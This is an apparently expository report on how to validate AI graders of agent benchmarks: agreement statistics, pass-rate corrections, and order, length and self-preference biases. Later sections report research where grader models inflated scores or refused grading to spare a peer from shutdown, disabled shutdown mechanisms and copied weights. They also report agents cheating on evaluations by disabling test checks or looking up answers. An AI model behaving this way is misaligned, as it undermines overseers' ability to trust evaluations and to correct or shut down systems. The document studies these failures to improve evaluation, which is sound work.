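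DeShong and colleagues propose to keep a grader if its agreement with experts is not distinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. But a grader tested on only ten runs would nearly always qualify, because a sample that small can rarely reveal a difference. They acknowledge the general point that failing to detect a difference isn't evidence of equivalence. It is safer to decide in advance how far the grader's agreement with experts may fall below the experts' agreement with each other, and to accept the grader only if the confidence interval rules out a larger gap.

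### When experts disagree

When two experts disagree about a label, the right response depends on why. If one overlooked something in the record, a discussion will settle the label. If they interpreted a criterion differently, the evaluator should rewrite the criterion and have people label new runs, because a grader that follows the old wording can't be correct under both interpretations.

Experts still disagree about some runs even when the rubric is clear. A majority vote gives these runs a label but doesn't show the disagreement. The evaluator can report the grader's errors separately for unanimous and split cases, since an error on a run where all the experts agreed is much stronger evidence against the grader. If there are many split cases, the evaluator can also publish two pass rates, one counting them all as passes and the other counting them all as failures.

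Human labels are a standard for checking graders, but they can be wrong. People miss details, and a group with the same training may make the same mistakes. Where a state check can settle whether a condition was met, its result should take precedence over the labelers' vote, provided that someone has tested the check.

### Percentages of what?

For GPT-5.4, the grader they chose, Drozdov and colleagues report 5.6% false positives and 7.0% false negatives. These are shares of all 341 items, so they can't serve as the error rates that a correction needs. The attorneys' majority failed 110 items, and GPT-5.4 passed 19 of them. It therefore passed 17% of the bad items, three times what a reader might conclude from the 5.6%. The published percentages allow the same conversion for all three candidates:

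| Grader | False positives, share of all items | False negatives, share of all items | Sensitivity | Specificity | Items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 90% | 83% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.9% | 9.7% | 86% | 91% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 10.3% | 85% | 90% | 60.7% |

The attorneys' majority passed 67.7% of the items. Drozdov and colleagues preferred GPT-5.4 because its pass rate was closest to that figure and its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. That makes sense for estimating a pass rate. Someone who wants to rely on individual passes would probably prefer Gemini, which passed about half as many bad items.

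The balance also depends on the share of criteria the agent met. If an agent met only 30% of its criteria, GPT-5.4 with the same sensitivity and specificity would pass 39% of them, because there would be far more unmet criteria to pass by mistake and fewer met ones to reject. A grader that gives the right average for one agent can therefore overrate a weaker one.

An evaluator should also test the grader on the verdict that the benchmark reports. *Legal Research Bench* bases its score on whole responses, and GPT-5.4 matched the majority on 39 of 45 of them (86.7%). Even if the 45 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 74% to 94%. Evaluators can't calculate the grader's accuracy on whole responses from its error rates on single items, because errors tend to cluster in certain responses, and only labels for whole responses show how much.

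### High agreement on a single agent

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest agreement between an AI grader and humans. The benchmark has 842 professional tasks, each built around a "skill", a written procedure for a type of work. GPT-5.5 grades whether an agent met each requirement, and it matched human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90.

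All 941 decisions came from runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 tasks, but the leaderboard ranks eight agents. Opus 4.8 is the strongest of them, and weaker agents may fail in ways that the grader judges less accurately. The researchers also had a second grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, score three agents on the same tasks. The table gives the share of tasks on which the agent had the skill and met every requirement for the finished work.

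| Agent | Graded by GPT-5.5 | Graded by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52% | 30% | 54% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 28% | none |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 20% | 8% | none |

The agents' ranking stays the same, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that their rubrics are robust. But Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 shrinks from ten points to two, or one task out of 50. The human labels support GPT-5.5's score for Opus 4.8. For the other two agents, nobody knows which grader is more accurate, so the size of the lead is unknown.

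The fall from 52% to 30% also comes from the strict scoring rule, under which one missed requirement fails the whole task. The average share of requirements that Opus 4.8 met fell only from 82.2% to 78.0%.

### Consistency and validity

A grader's verdicts can be consistent, meaning that they agree with each other, without being valid, meaning that they are right. Consistency is much easier to measure because it requires no human labels, so it is tempting to report it as if it were evidence of accuracy.

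Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a study of freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. They had GPT-5.4 write legal assessments of 22 cases. Three senior law students and three AI graders then rated the four steps of each argument against the court's own reasoning. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several raters and ordered scores.

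| What the raters judged | Humans with each other | AI graders with each other | Each AI grader with the human consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a step is present | 97% the same | not given | 96 to 98% the same |
| How fully a step is argued, 1 to 5 | alpha 0.09 | alpha 0.41 | correlation 0.16 to 0.33 |
| How concise the assessment is, 1 to 5 | alpha 0.11 | alpha 0.08 | correlation 0.23 to 0.28 |

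When scoring how fully the steps were argued, the AI graders agreed with each other far more than the students did, but they agreed only weakly with the students' average scores. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI graders share a pattern of their own and can't replace human judgment. An evaluator who had looked only at the AI graders' agreement with each other (0.41) might have trusted them more than the students.

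There is another possible reason for the weak correlations, which is that the students' scores were a poor yardstick. The students gave almost everything a 4 or a 5, and 87% of their ratings were within one point of each other. This makes alpha low even though they rarely disagreed by much, but it also means that their scores hardly separate better arguments from worse ones. A standard formula from test theory gives a rough idea of the effect. If one rater's reliability is 0.09, the average of three raters has a reliability of

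(3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Even a perfect grader would then correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks less bad compared with that maximum. The study therefore gives good reason not to assume that these graders are valid, but its labels are too noisy to show that they are invalid. More raters, or a scale with clearer distinctions near the top, would give a better test.

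Some measures of consistency reflect the test set more than the grader. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines a coefficient called KR-20, which is high when answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others too. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had built the answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20 was 0.522 for the grader's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a flawless grader would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the grader's error rate held fixed, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

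Comparing the grader's verdicts with the correct ones was far more useful. It showed that the grader was lenient, since it credited answers with 10.4% of the points they were missing and rejected only 0.1% of the points they contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors, so an evaluator could start by rewriting those five.

### A strict grader that ranks well

A grader can also be valid for one purpose and misleading for another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, without tools, on legal questions. GPT-5.4 marked a sample of the answers from 1 to 5. A legal expert, helped by two students who checked every cited law, scored 323 of the same answers without seeing GPT-5.4's marks or the models' names.

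The grader ranked the models in nearly the same order as the expert team, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But its average mark was 2.32, compared with the experts' 2.85, and it rated 8.8% of the answers as useful to a practicing lawyer, compared with the experts' 41.8%. Someone could use its ranking to choose between the models, but its scores would badly mislead a law firm deciding whether any of them is good enough to use.

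Even the ranking needs some caution, because the grader's average deviation from the humans ranged from 1.04 points too low for one model to 0.36 points too high for another. Two equally good models could therefore end up 1.4 points apart on a five-point scale. Part of this spread must be chance, since each model had only about 22 answers in the human sample. Manrique and colleagues also scored the answers with a second automatic method, and its ranking correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.97, more closely than GPT-5.4's did with the experts'. The second method couldn't have revealed GPT-5.4's strictness, because it uses a different scale and doesn't draw on practicing lawyers' views of what makes an answer useful.

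If a grader is consistently too strict, the evaluator can lower the passing score. The evaluator should test the new threshold on separate human labels, because it will fit chance patterns in the labels used to choose it.

### Correcting the pass rate

Pass-or-fail verdicts allow a more general correction. The runs that a grader passes consist of good runs that it recognizes and bad runs that it lets through:

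observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 50% of an agent's runs, the corrected rate is (0.50 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43%. At that rate, about 429 of 1,000 runs are good, and the grader passes 386 of them. It also passes 114 of the 571 bad runs, for a total of 500 passes, which matches the observed 50%.

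The denominator measures how informative the grader is. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The grader of Colombian legal answers recognized about a fifth of the useful answers and almost never passed a useless one, so its denominator would be about 0.2. A one-point error in the observed rate would then become an error of about five points in the corrected rate.

The formula can also produce impossible results. If the grader with a specificity of 0.80 passed only 15% of an agent's runs, the corrected rate would be −7%. This may be due to chance, or the grader's specificity may be higher on this agent's runs than on the labeled ones. Replacing the −7% with 0% would hide this possible difference.

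### Two agents, one correction

The correction assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the labeled runs as on the runs whose results are being corrected. This assumption can fail when the grader scores several agents, because one agent's failures may look more like successes than another's.

Suppose that two agents both succeed on 43% of their runs. The grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.80 for Agent A and 0.70 for Agent B. If the evaluator measured the error rates only on Agent A, the results are:

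| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 43% | 43% |
| Observed rate | 50% | 56% |
| Rate after correcting both with Agent A's error rates | 43% | 51% |

The correction increases Agent B's false lead from six points to eight, because dividing by 0.70 enlarges every difference between observed rates, whether the agents or the grader caused it. Applying the same correction to every agent can therefore make a biased comparison worse while making it look more rigorous. It also never changes the order of the agents, so it can't fix a wrong ranking.

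The solution is to label runs from each agent and estimate the grader's error rates separately for each one. A new version of an agent needs new labels, particularly if its developers trained it with the same grader. Harder tasks can also change the error rates if they produce subtler failures, which is another reason to include every level of difficulty in the sample.

### The uncertainty of the human sample

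A corrected rate depends on two samples, the runs that the grader scored and the runs that people labeled. Both are finite, and both add to the uncertainty. For the correction formula, the squared standard error is approximately:

[ q(1 − q)/N + p² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here q is the observed rate among N graded runs, p is the corrected rate, Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of good and bad runs in the human sample. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the margin of a 95% confidence interval.

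Suppose people label 200 of Agent A's runs, chosen at random, and the grader alone scores 1,000 others. Of the 200, 86 are good, and the grader passes 77 of them. It also passes 23 of the 114 bad ones. The corrected rate is again 43%, but its margin of error is about eight points. An evaluator who ignored the human sample's uncertainty and used only the usual margin for 1,000 runs would report three points. Having the grader score more runs hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would reduce the margin only to about seven points.

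That is slightly worse than using the 200 human labels alone, which give a success rate of 43% with a margin of error of about seven points. The formula does worse because it uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, and not to estimate the success rate directly.

When the labeled runs are a random sample of the agent's runs, there is a better way to combine the two:

estimated rate = grader's pass rate on the 1,000 runs + (human pass rate − grader's pass rate on the 200 runs)

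In the example, this gives 50% + (43% − 50%) = 43%. The correction is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a family of statistical methods for combining a few reliable labels with many machine predictions.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's pass rate, uncorrected | 50% | 3 points, around the wrong value |
| Correction formula | 43% | 8 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 43% | 7 points |
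| Prediction-powered inference, simplest form | 43% | 6 points |

A refined version gives a weak grader less weight and would reduce the margin to about five points. The simplest form is as precise as about 240 human labels, so the 1,000 gradings save the work of labeling only 40 runs. A more accurate grader would save much more labor, even after correction. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the same 200 labels and 1,000 gradings would be as precise as almost 500 human labels.

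Prediction-powered inference also handles the two agents correctly if each has its own labels. Agent B's human pass rate would be about 43%, 13 points below the grader's 56%. But with 200 labels for each agent, the margin of error on the difference between them is about nine points, so a five-point lead would still be inconclusive. The older formula remains useful when the labeled runs are not a random sample, such as when the evaluator deliberately labeled equal numbers of good and bad runs.

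All these margins are too small if the labels aren't independent. Several criteria from one response, or several runs of one task, tend to share errors. In Zhu's test, the 10.4% rate of wrongly accepted points came from about 800 verdicts, which would give a margin of two percentage points if the verdicts were independent. But they covered only 13 questions, and resampling whole questions gave an interval of 5.5% to 15.5%. Drozdov and colleagues found that pooling 13 models' answers to the same legal questions made the variance almost six times what it would be with independent answers. Labeling more tasks is therefore usually better than labeling more criteria or more runs of the same task.

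### What a published result should state

Most of these problems are visible only if the publication includes the right numbers. For any result that comes from an AI grader, a reader should be able to find:

1. The grader's model and version, its instructions and rubric, the evidence it received, and the number of gradings per run.
2. How the evaluator chose the labeled runs, with the number of runs, tasks and agents.
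3. Who labeled them, what qualified these people, and whether they could see the grader's verdicts or the agents' names.
4. How often the labelers agreed before any discussion, and how the evaluator settled the disagreements.
5. The counts of good and bad runs that the grader passed and failed, for the verdict that the headline score uses. If the result compares agents, these counts should appear for each agent.
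6. The uncorrected pass rate, the corrected one, and an interval that covers the uncertainty of the human sample and groups runs of the same task.
7. The number of failed gradings. In Zhu's test, 30 of 210 answers had no usable verdicts, and all 30 came from three questions.
8. How much the result changes with another grading model or another wording of the instructions.

Zhu recommends that anyone who reports a consistency coefficient also report the same coefficient computed on the correct labels. If the two match, the coefficient provides no information about the grader's own errors.

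For Agent A, the main part of such a statement could read: "The grader passed 50% of 1,000 runs. Three people labeled another 200 runs, drawn at random from different tasks, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader passed 77 of the 86 runs they labeled good and 23 of the 114 they labeled bad. The corrected success rate is 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37 to 49%."

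## Biases that appear without any attempt to mislead

Comparing a grader's verdicts with human labels shows how often the grader is wrong, but not why. Some errors are random. Others tend to go in one direction because the grader responds to something unrelated to the quality of the work, such as which of two runs it reads first. These biases appear even when no agent tries to exploit them, and repeated grading doesn't average them out. To isolate one, an evaluator changes a single irrelevant feature, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the verdict changes.

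### Order of presentation

A grader that compares two runs has already read the first when it reads the second, and it may also favor a label such as "A" regardless of the text that follows it. The standard test is to grade each pair twice, swapping the order the second time.

KC did this when testing a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on deliberately damaged texts, using 100 pairs in each of four languages. The counts below follow from the published rates, assuming the grader never declared a tie.

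| Language | Same text chosen in both orders | Of these, correct | First position chosen both times | Second position chosen both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63 | 63 | 22 | 15 |
| Hindi | 67 | 67 | 21 | 12 |
| Arabic | 64 | 59 | 16 | 20 |
| Swahili | 48 | 40 | 22 | 30 |

In English, the better text won only seven percentage points more often when it came first, but swapping the order reversed the verdict on 37 of the 100 pairs. Some reversals favored the first position and others the second, so they partly canceled out in the average. An evaluator should therefore report the share of reversals as well as the average effect.

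The verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were correct in 229 of 242 cases. Swapping may filter out errors less well in other comparisons, because the damage was fairly crude and the pairs for each language came from only ten original texts. Two competent runs of the same task would be harder to tell apart.

### What 100 swapped pairs can show

Suppose a grader compares runs by agents A and B on 100 tasks, judging each pair in both orders. It picks the same agent both times on 70 tasks, choosing A on 42 and B on 28. On the other 30, its choice depends on the order. It picks whichever run comes first on 24 of these and whichever comes second on six.

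| Method of counting | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| A always first | 66% |
| A always second | 48% |
| Both orders, with half a win each for a reversal | 57% |
| Surviving verdicts only | 60% |

With a single order, the evaluator could have reported either a large lead for A or a narrow loss.

Order didn't decide the 70 verdicts that stayed the same when the two runs were swapped, but those verdicts can still be wrong. A run keeps its length, style and author when it changes position, so swapping can't reveal a bias toward any of these. The 42 to 28 split is also weak evidence that agent A is better, since two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

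The 30 reversals favor neither agent. They show that the grader's preference was too weak to outweigh the effect of position, but not that the runs were equally good. Counting each reversal as half a win for each agent keeps it in the result, while dropping the reversals makes A's lead look larger and hides how often the verdict depended on position. If these tasks matter, a person should grade them.

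Some reversals may be random. If the grader chose at random on certain pairs, about half of those verdicts would stay the same after the swap by chance. If all 30 reversals arose this way, about 30 of the 70 unchanged verdicts would also be random, and only 40 would reflect real preferences. But random choices would split the reversals about 15 to 15, so the 24 to 6 split suggests that order explains most of them. Grading some pairs twice in the same order would measure the randomness directly.

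Swapping doubles the cost of grading. A grader that scores one run at a time avoids the problem.

### Length

Longer answers often contain more useful material, so a grader can come to treat length as a sign of quality. A correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias, because the longer answers may be better. KC's test makes the longer text worse by padding it with repeated sentences. The grader preferred the padded text in 3 of 40 gradings in English, 7 of 40 in Arabic and in Swahili, and 10 of 40 in Hindi. The test used ten source texts per language, so the differences between languages could be due to chance. It also covers only repetition, and a grader that doesn't reward repetition may still reward new but irrelevant material.

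For trajectories, KC defines a test that adds redundant steps to a correct run and counts how often the grader prefers the longer version, but it reports no results for this test. The test matters for agents because an agent that looks up the same order three times has done more visible work without doing the task any better. If the grader scores runs one at a time, the evaluator can compare the same run's scores with and without the added steps.

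The usual remedy is to tell the grader to ignore length. A rubric that lists only the conditions in the request is probably more reliable, because redundant steps can't satisfy any of them. If efficiency matters, a program can count the steps.

### Confident style

According to Google guidance summarized in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), LLM judges can give higher scores to longer and more confident-sounding answers even when they are inaccurate. The guidance also describes a halo effect, in which clear formatting or good writing raises an answer's marks on unrelated criteria, such as factual accuracy.

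Testing for this bias requires two versions of a report that make the same claims, one in plain wording and one in assertive wording, so that any difference in the scores comes from style. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests graders on similarly altered answers for several biases, including length and assertiveness. Most of the graders were severely biased in several ways, and even strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to some of the alterations. That model dates from early 2025, so the result doesn't establish how newer graders behave.

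Google recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion, so that good writing can't raise the mark for accuracy. But Dev and colleagues found that dividing a rubric into smaller criteria reduced agreement with experts. For agents, a simpler way to limit the effect of style is to judge the outcome from what the environment returned and check the agent's closing message separately.

### Wrong tool arguments

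A grader that follows the overall story of a run can miss a wrong value in one tool call, such as the date 13 May in the hotel run. KC tests for this by changing one argument in a correct run, or deleting a required one, and having the grader choose between the original and the altered run. Comparing the results with those for missing steps or invented tools shows whether graders are especially poor at catching argument errors.

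KC also proposes showing the grader either the tool calls alone or the full record with the agent's reasoning. If the grader catches more wrong arguments in the tool calls when it doesn't see the reasoning, the reasoning is probably distracting it.

KC has no results for these tests either. The tests are flawed because they change the recorded value without running the tool again, so the tool's answer still matches the original value. For example, a booking call altered to 13 May might be followed by a confirmation for 12 May, and a grader could notice the contradiction. In a real run, the confirmation would also be for 13 May. Mohammadi's method is more realistic because it replays the altered run in a fresh environment.

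The best remedy is to have a program check the arguments against any values stated in the request. An AI grader can then judge the arguments that need interpretation, such as a search phrase for a vague question.

### Separating self-preference from quality

Self-preference is harder to measure because a model that usually chooses its own answers may be biased, or it may have written the better answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, credit Panickssery, Bowman and Feng with showing in 2024 that graders can recognize their own text and tend to favor it. Researchers have since tried to measure how much of that preference remains after accounting for answer quality.

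*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) uses outside graders to check whether a model is justified in preferring its own news summary to another. The study counts the model's choice as legitimate if the graders also prefer its summary, and as illegitimate self-preference if they prefer the other one. It discards pairs on which the verdict depends on the order of the summaries.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that counting how often a grader picks its own worse answer can overstate self-preference, because a grader that can't tell which answer is better will often pick the worse one, whoever wrote it. For example, if a model picks its own worse answer in 30% of cases and comparable worse answers by other models in 27%, only three percentage points are self-preference, and the rest is ordinary error.

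The study reproduced four earlier papers on self-preference and added a comparison of this kind. On average, the grader's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% of the experiments should have shown no bias or a bias against the model's own work. Some self-preference remained, but much less than the original papers reported.

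### Twenty models and pairs of similar quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues avoided human labels by comparing answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to a question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, in both orders. The researchers measured:

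self-preference = share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer in both orders − baseline

The baseline comes from pairs of equal answers by two other models. The researchers label one answer in each pair as the target and count how often the grader chooses it in both orders.

| Model | Own answer chosen | Baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
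| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored those of others, and three showed little preference either way, so "self-preference" is a misleading name for the general pattern. These results suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores its own answers too low, so an evaluator who lowered those scores to correct for self-preference would make them less accurate.

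More capable models weren't fairer. The researchers also tested each model on 100 pairs with a clear difference in quality. Of the 13 models that chose the better answer at least 80% of the time, six favored themselves by more than eight points, four favored others by more than eight, and three were close to neutral, so a strong model isn't necessarily an unbiased grader. The published figures give a correlation of only about 0.17 between success on the clear pairs and self-preference across the 20 models, which hardly supports the claim in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) that greater capability can make the bias worse.

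The pairs used to measure self-preference may not be equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point margin. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, human experts' classifications of pairs as equal or unequal matched the automatic ones 79.8% of the time. Some apparent self-preference may therefore reflect real differences in quality that the scoring models missed.

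The baseline also doesn't remove general preferences for style and length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. It counts each pair of outside answers twice, once from each side, and a grader can consistently choose only one of the two, so the baseline equals half the share of outside pairs on which the grader is consistent, whatever style it prefers. If a grader prefers long answers and also writes them, that preference still counts as self-preference. The study establishes that many graders treat their own answers differently, but not that they do so because the answers are their own.

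### Familiar wording and related models

Familiar wording is a plausible reason that graders favor their own writing. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and its own writing is usually among the text to which it assigns the highest probability. According to Tech Times, graders give higher marks to high-probability text, whoever wrote it. If so, a grader would also favor a different model that writes in a similar way.

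A grader and the agent it grades can be similar because of training data. Many developers train models on text that other models generated, and the trained model picks up some of the generator's style. A 2025 paper by Li, Sun and colleagues calls the resulting bias "preference leakage" when the grader is related to the generator. Tech Times lists three such relationships: the two are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family. Grades may thus be biased even when the grader and the agent come from different developers, because the agent learned from text generated by models related to the grader. Outsiders can rarely check this, since most developers don't disclose where their training data came from.

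Researchers could test for this bias by training two copies of one model on the same tasks, each with solutions written by a different developer's model, and then having models from both developers grade the two copies. If each grader favors the copy trained on solutions from its own developer's model, the training data is the likely cause.

The evidence that models favor others in their family is weaker than the evidence that models differ in how they treat their own work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied graders that handle both images and text. All of them favored their own outputs to some degree. Among models based on Qwen, 9 of the 12 pairings of a grader with a different model showed a positive bias. If each pairing were equally likely to show a positive or negative bias, at least nine would be positive about 7% of the time, so this result could be due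 to chance.

### Hiding the author and dividing the verdict

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that labels naming the author can bias a grader in either direction, so evaluators have reason to remove the author's name from a run before grading it. Removing the name has no downside and eliminates the label's effect, but it leaves the author's wording in place. A trajectory may also contain the model's name in a log or a file path, so a program should search the whole record for it.

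Rewriting every run in a neutral style would hide more of the original style, but the rewriting model could change the facts and leave traces of its own style. For agents, it is safer to show the grader the actions and results without the prose.

Yang and colleagues tested another remedy on four models that strongly favored themselves. The grader chose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the majority decided the verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. Most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from about 31 points to nine. For the other three models, the average reduction works out to between 10% and 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. Asking graders to explain their reasoning before the verdict sometimes slightly increased the bias.

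Separate yes/no criteria should help for a similar reason, especially if each one refers to a fact in the record. "Does the confirmation show 12 May?" leaves much less room for taste than "Is the answer clear?" However, a program could also answer the first question, so yes/no criteria are most effective where an evaluator least needs an AI grader.

### Graders that know what a low score will do

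A grader may also respond to the consequences of its verdict. In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that models sometimes inflated scores when a low score would lead to another model's shutdown. They call this "peer preservation". *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) lists the seven models they tested: Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7).

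*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes two grading tasks set at a fictional AI company. In one, the grader scored 20 outputs by another model, which would be removed if the result fell below a threshold. The researchers had designed the outputs to fail. In the other task, the grader summarized a year of financial results and graded them from A to C. The company had consistently lost money, so the guidelines required a C, which triggered the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the grader to protect the other model. It learned from files, its instructions or a stored memory how well the two had worked together, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

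According to Kahn, graders raised failing scores above the threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for accepting wrong answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse openly, on the grounds that shutting down the other model was unethical.

The most striking published rates are for behaviors other than inflating grades. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials with a trusted peer, and Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights to a different server in up to 97%. For the grading tasks, the researchers compare scores with a baseline. They need one because a grader can misjudge bad work even when nothing depends on the result.

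Berkeley RDI's newsletter, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), uses "peer preservation" to describe observed behavior and makes no claim about consciousness or intent. Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught models to avoid harm too broadly.

Other researchers doubt that the experiments reveal much about real graders. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the criticism that the models may have recognized an artificial setting. It also quotes Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who thinks the more robust view is that "models are just doing weird things". The experimenters did see models copy weights while running in commercial agent software, but that doesn't resolve the objection for grading.

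The replication partly resolves the doubts about reliability. It covered five of the models and, in most scenarios, again found more leniency toward peers with a good history. The size of the effect was less stable. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in this test, leniency toward humans and toward AI systems didn't differ significantly, so loyalty among AI systems is an unlikely explanation for the leniency. A general reluctance to cause harm fits better, though the replication didn't test for causes.

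Evaluators can largely avoid this leniency, even without knowing its cause, by withholding information the grader doesn't need, such as what happens after a low score, which agent it is grading, and whether it has worked with that agent before. To test for leniency, an evaluator can have the grader score the same runs with and without a stated consequence and compare the scores. The risk is greatest in systems where agents work together, share a memory and review each other, because the reviewer may receive all this information as part of its job.

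### When a panel helps

A panel combines verdicts from several graders. If three graders are each wrong on 20% of runs and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is wrong on about 10%. If they are all wrong on the same runs, the majority verdict is still wrong on 20%, and the graders' agreement makes the wrong verdicts look more certain.

Real panels lie between these extremes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent graders a panel is worth:

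effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A panel of k graders whose errors have an average correlation of r is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent graders. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of graders with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine graders were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these shared errors came from labeling something a contradiction when it wasn't.

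*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders with openly available weights provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In one of its examples, treating 1,000 votes on 100 pairs as independent gave a statistically significant result (z = 2.03), but treating each pair as one observation did not (z = 1.52). Using different models reduces the correlation between graders' errors. Two graders that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

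Graders with different designs can share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 items that a specialized decision model had confidently graded wrong. The language models made the same error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. The reason may be that the criterion, read literally, clearly supports an answter that differs from the human label. Adding graders can't fix this, but rewriting the criterion or correcting the label might.

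Google's guidance recommends running at least two models and comparing their assessments as a way to detect deteriorating evaluation without immediate human review. Disagreement between graders is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence because they may share an error. Only human labels or a state check can reveal shared errors, and an evaluator should use them to confirm that a panel of graders is more accurate than its best member before paying for it.

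Panels are more useful against self-preference, because the members' biases often differ. If one of three graders adds nine points to the score of its own developer's agent, the panel's average for that agent rises by only three. But an agent whose developer has no grader on the panel gets no bonus. Excluding each grader from scoring its own developer's agent creates another problem, because different panels then score different agents. Graders can differ greatly in strictness, as the two in the *SkillForgeBench* comparison did. It is better to use the same panel for every agent, choose graders from developers with no agent in the comparison where possible, and publish each grader's scores separately.

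## When the graded agent targets the grader

Graders make some mistakes on their own, but an agent can also cause mistakes that benefit it. It can interfere with the scoring program or its data, for example by changing the tests that decide whether its work passes. Or it can influence what an AI grader concludes from the text it reads, as some students in Taiwan did with their essays. Good isolation can protect a scoring program almost completely, but it can't protect an AI grader from misleading text, because the grader has to read something the agent produced.

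An agent can take either route without intending to deceive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, even if the agent broke no stated rule and could not have known better. This is the right definition for anyone deciding whether to believe a score.

### What CAISI found in its own logs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the group at NIST that tests AI models, built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman (2025) report cases of successful cheating on three benchmarks.

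| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Looked up answers online | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Consulted or installed newer versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | At least 4.8% |

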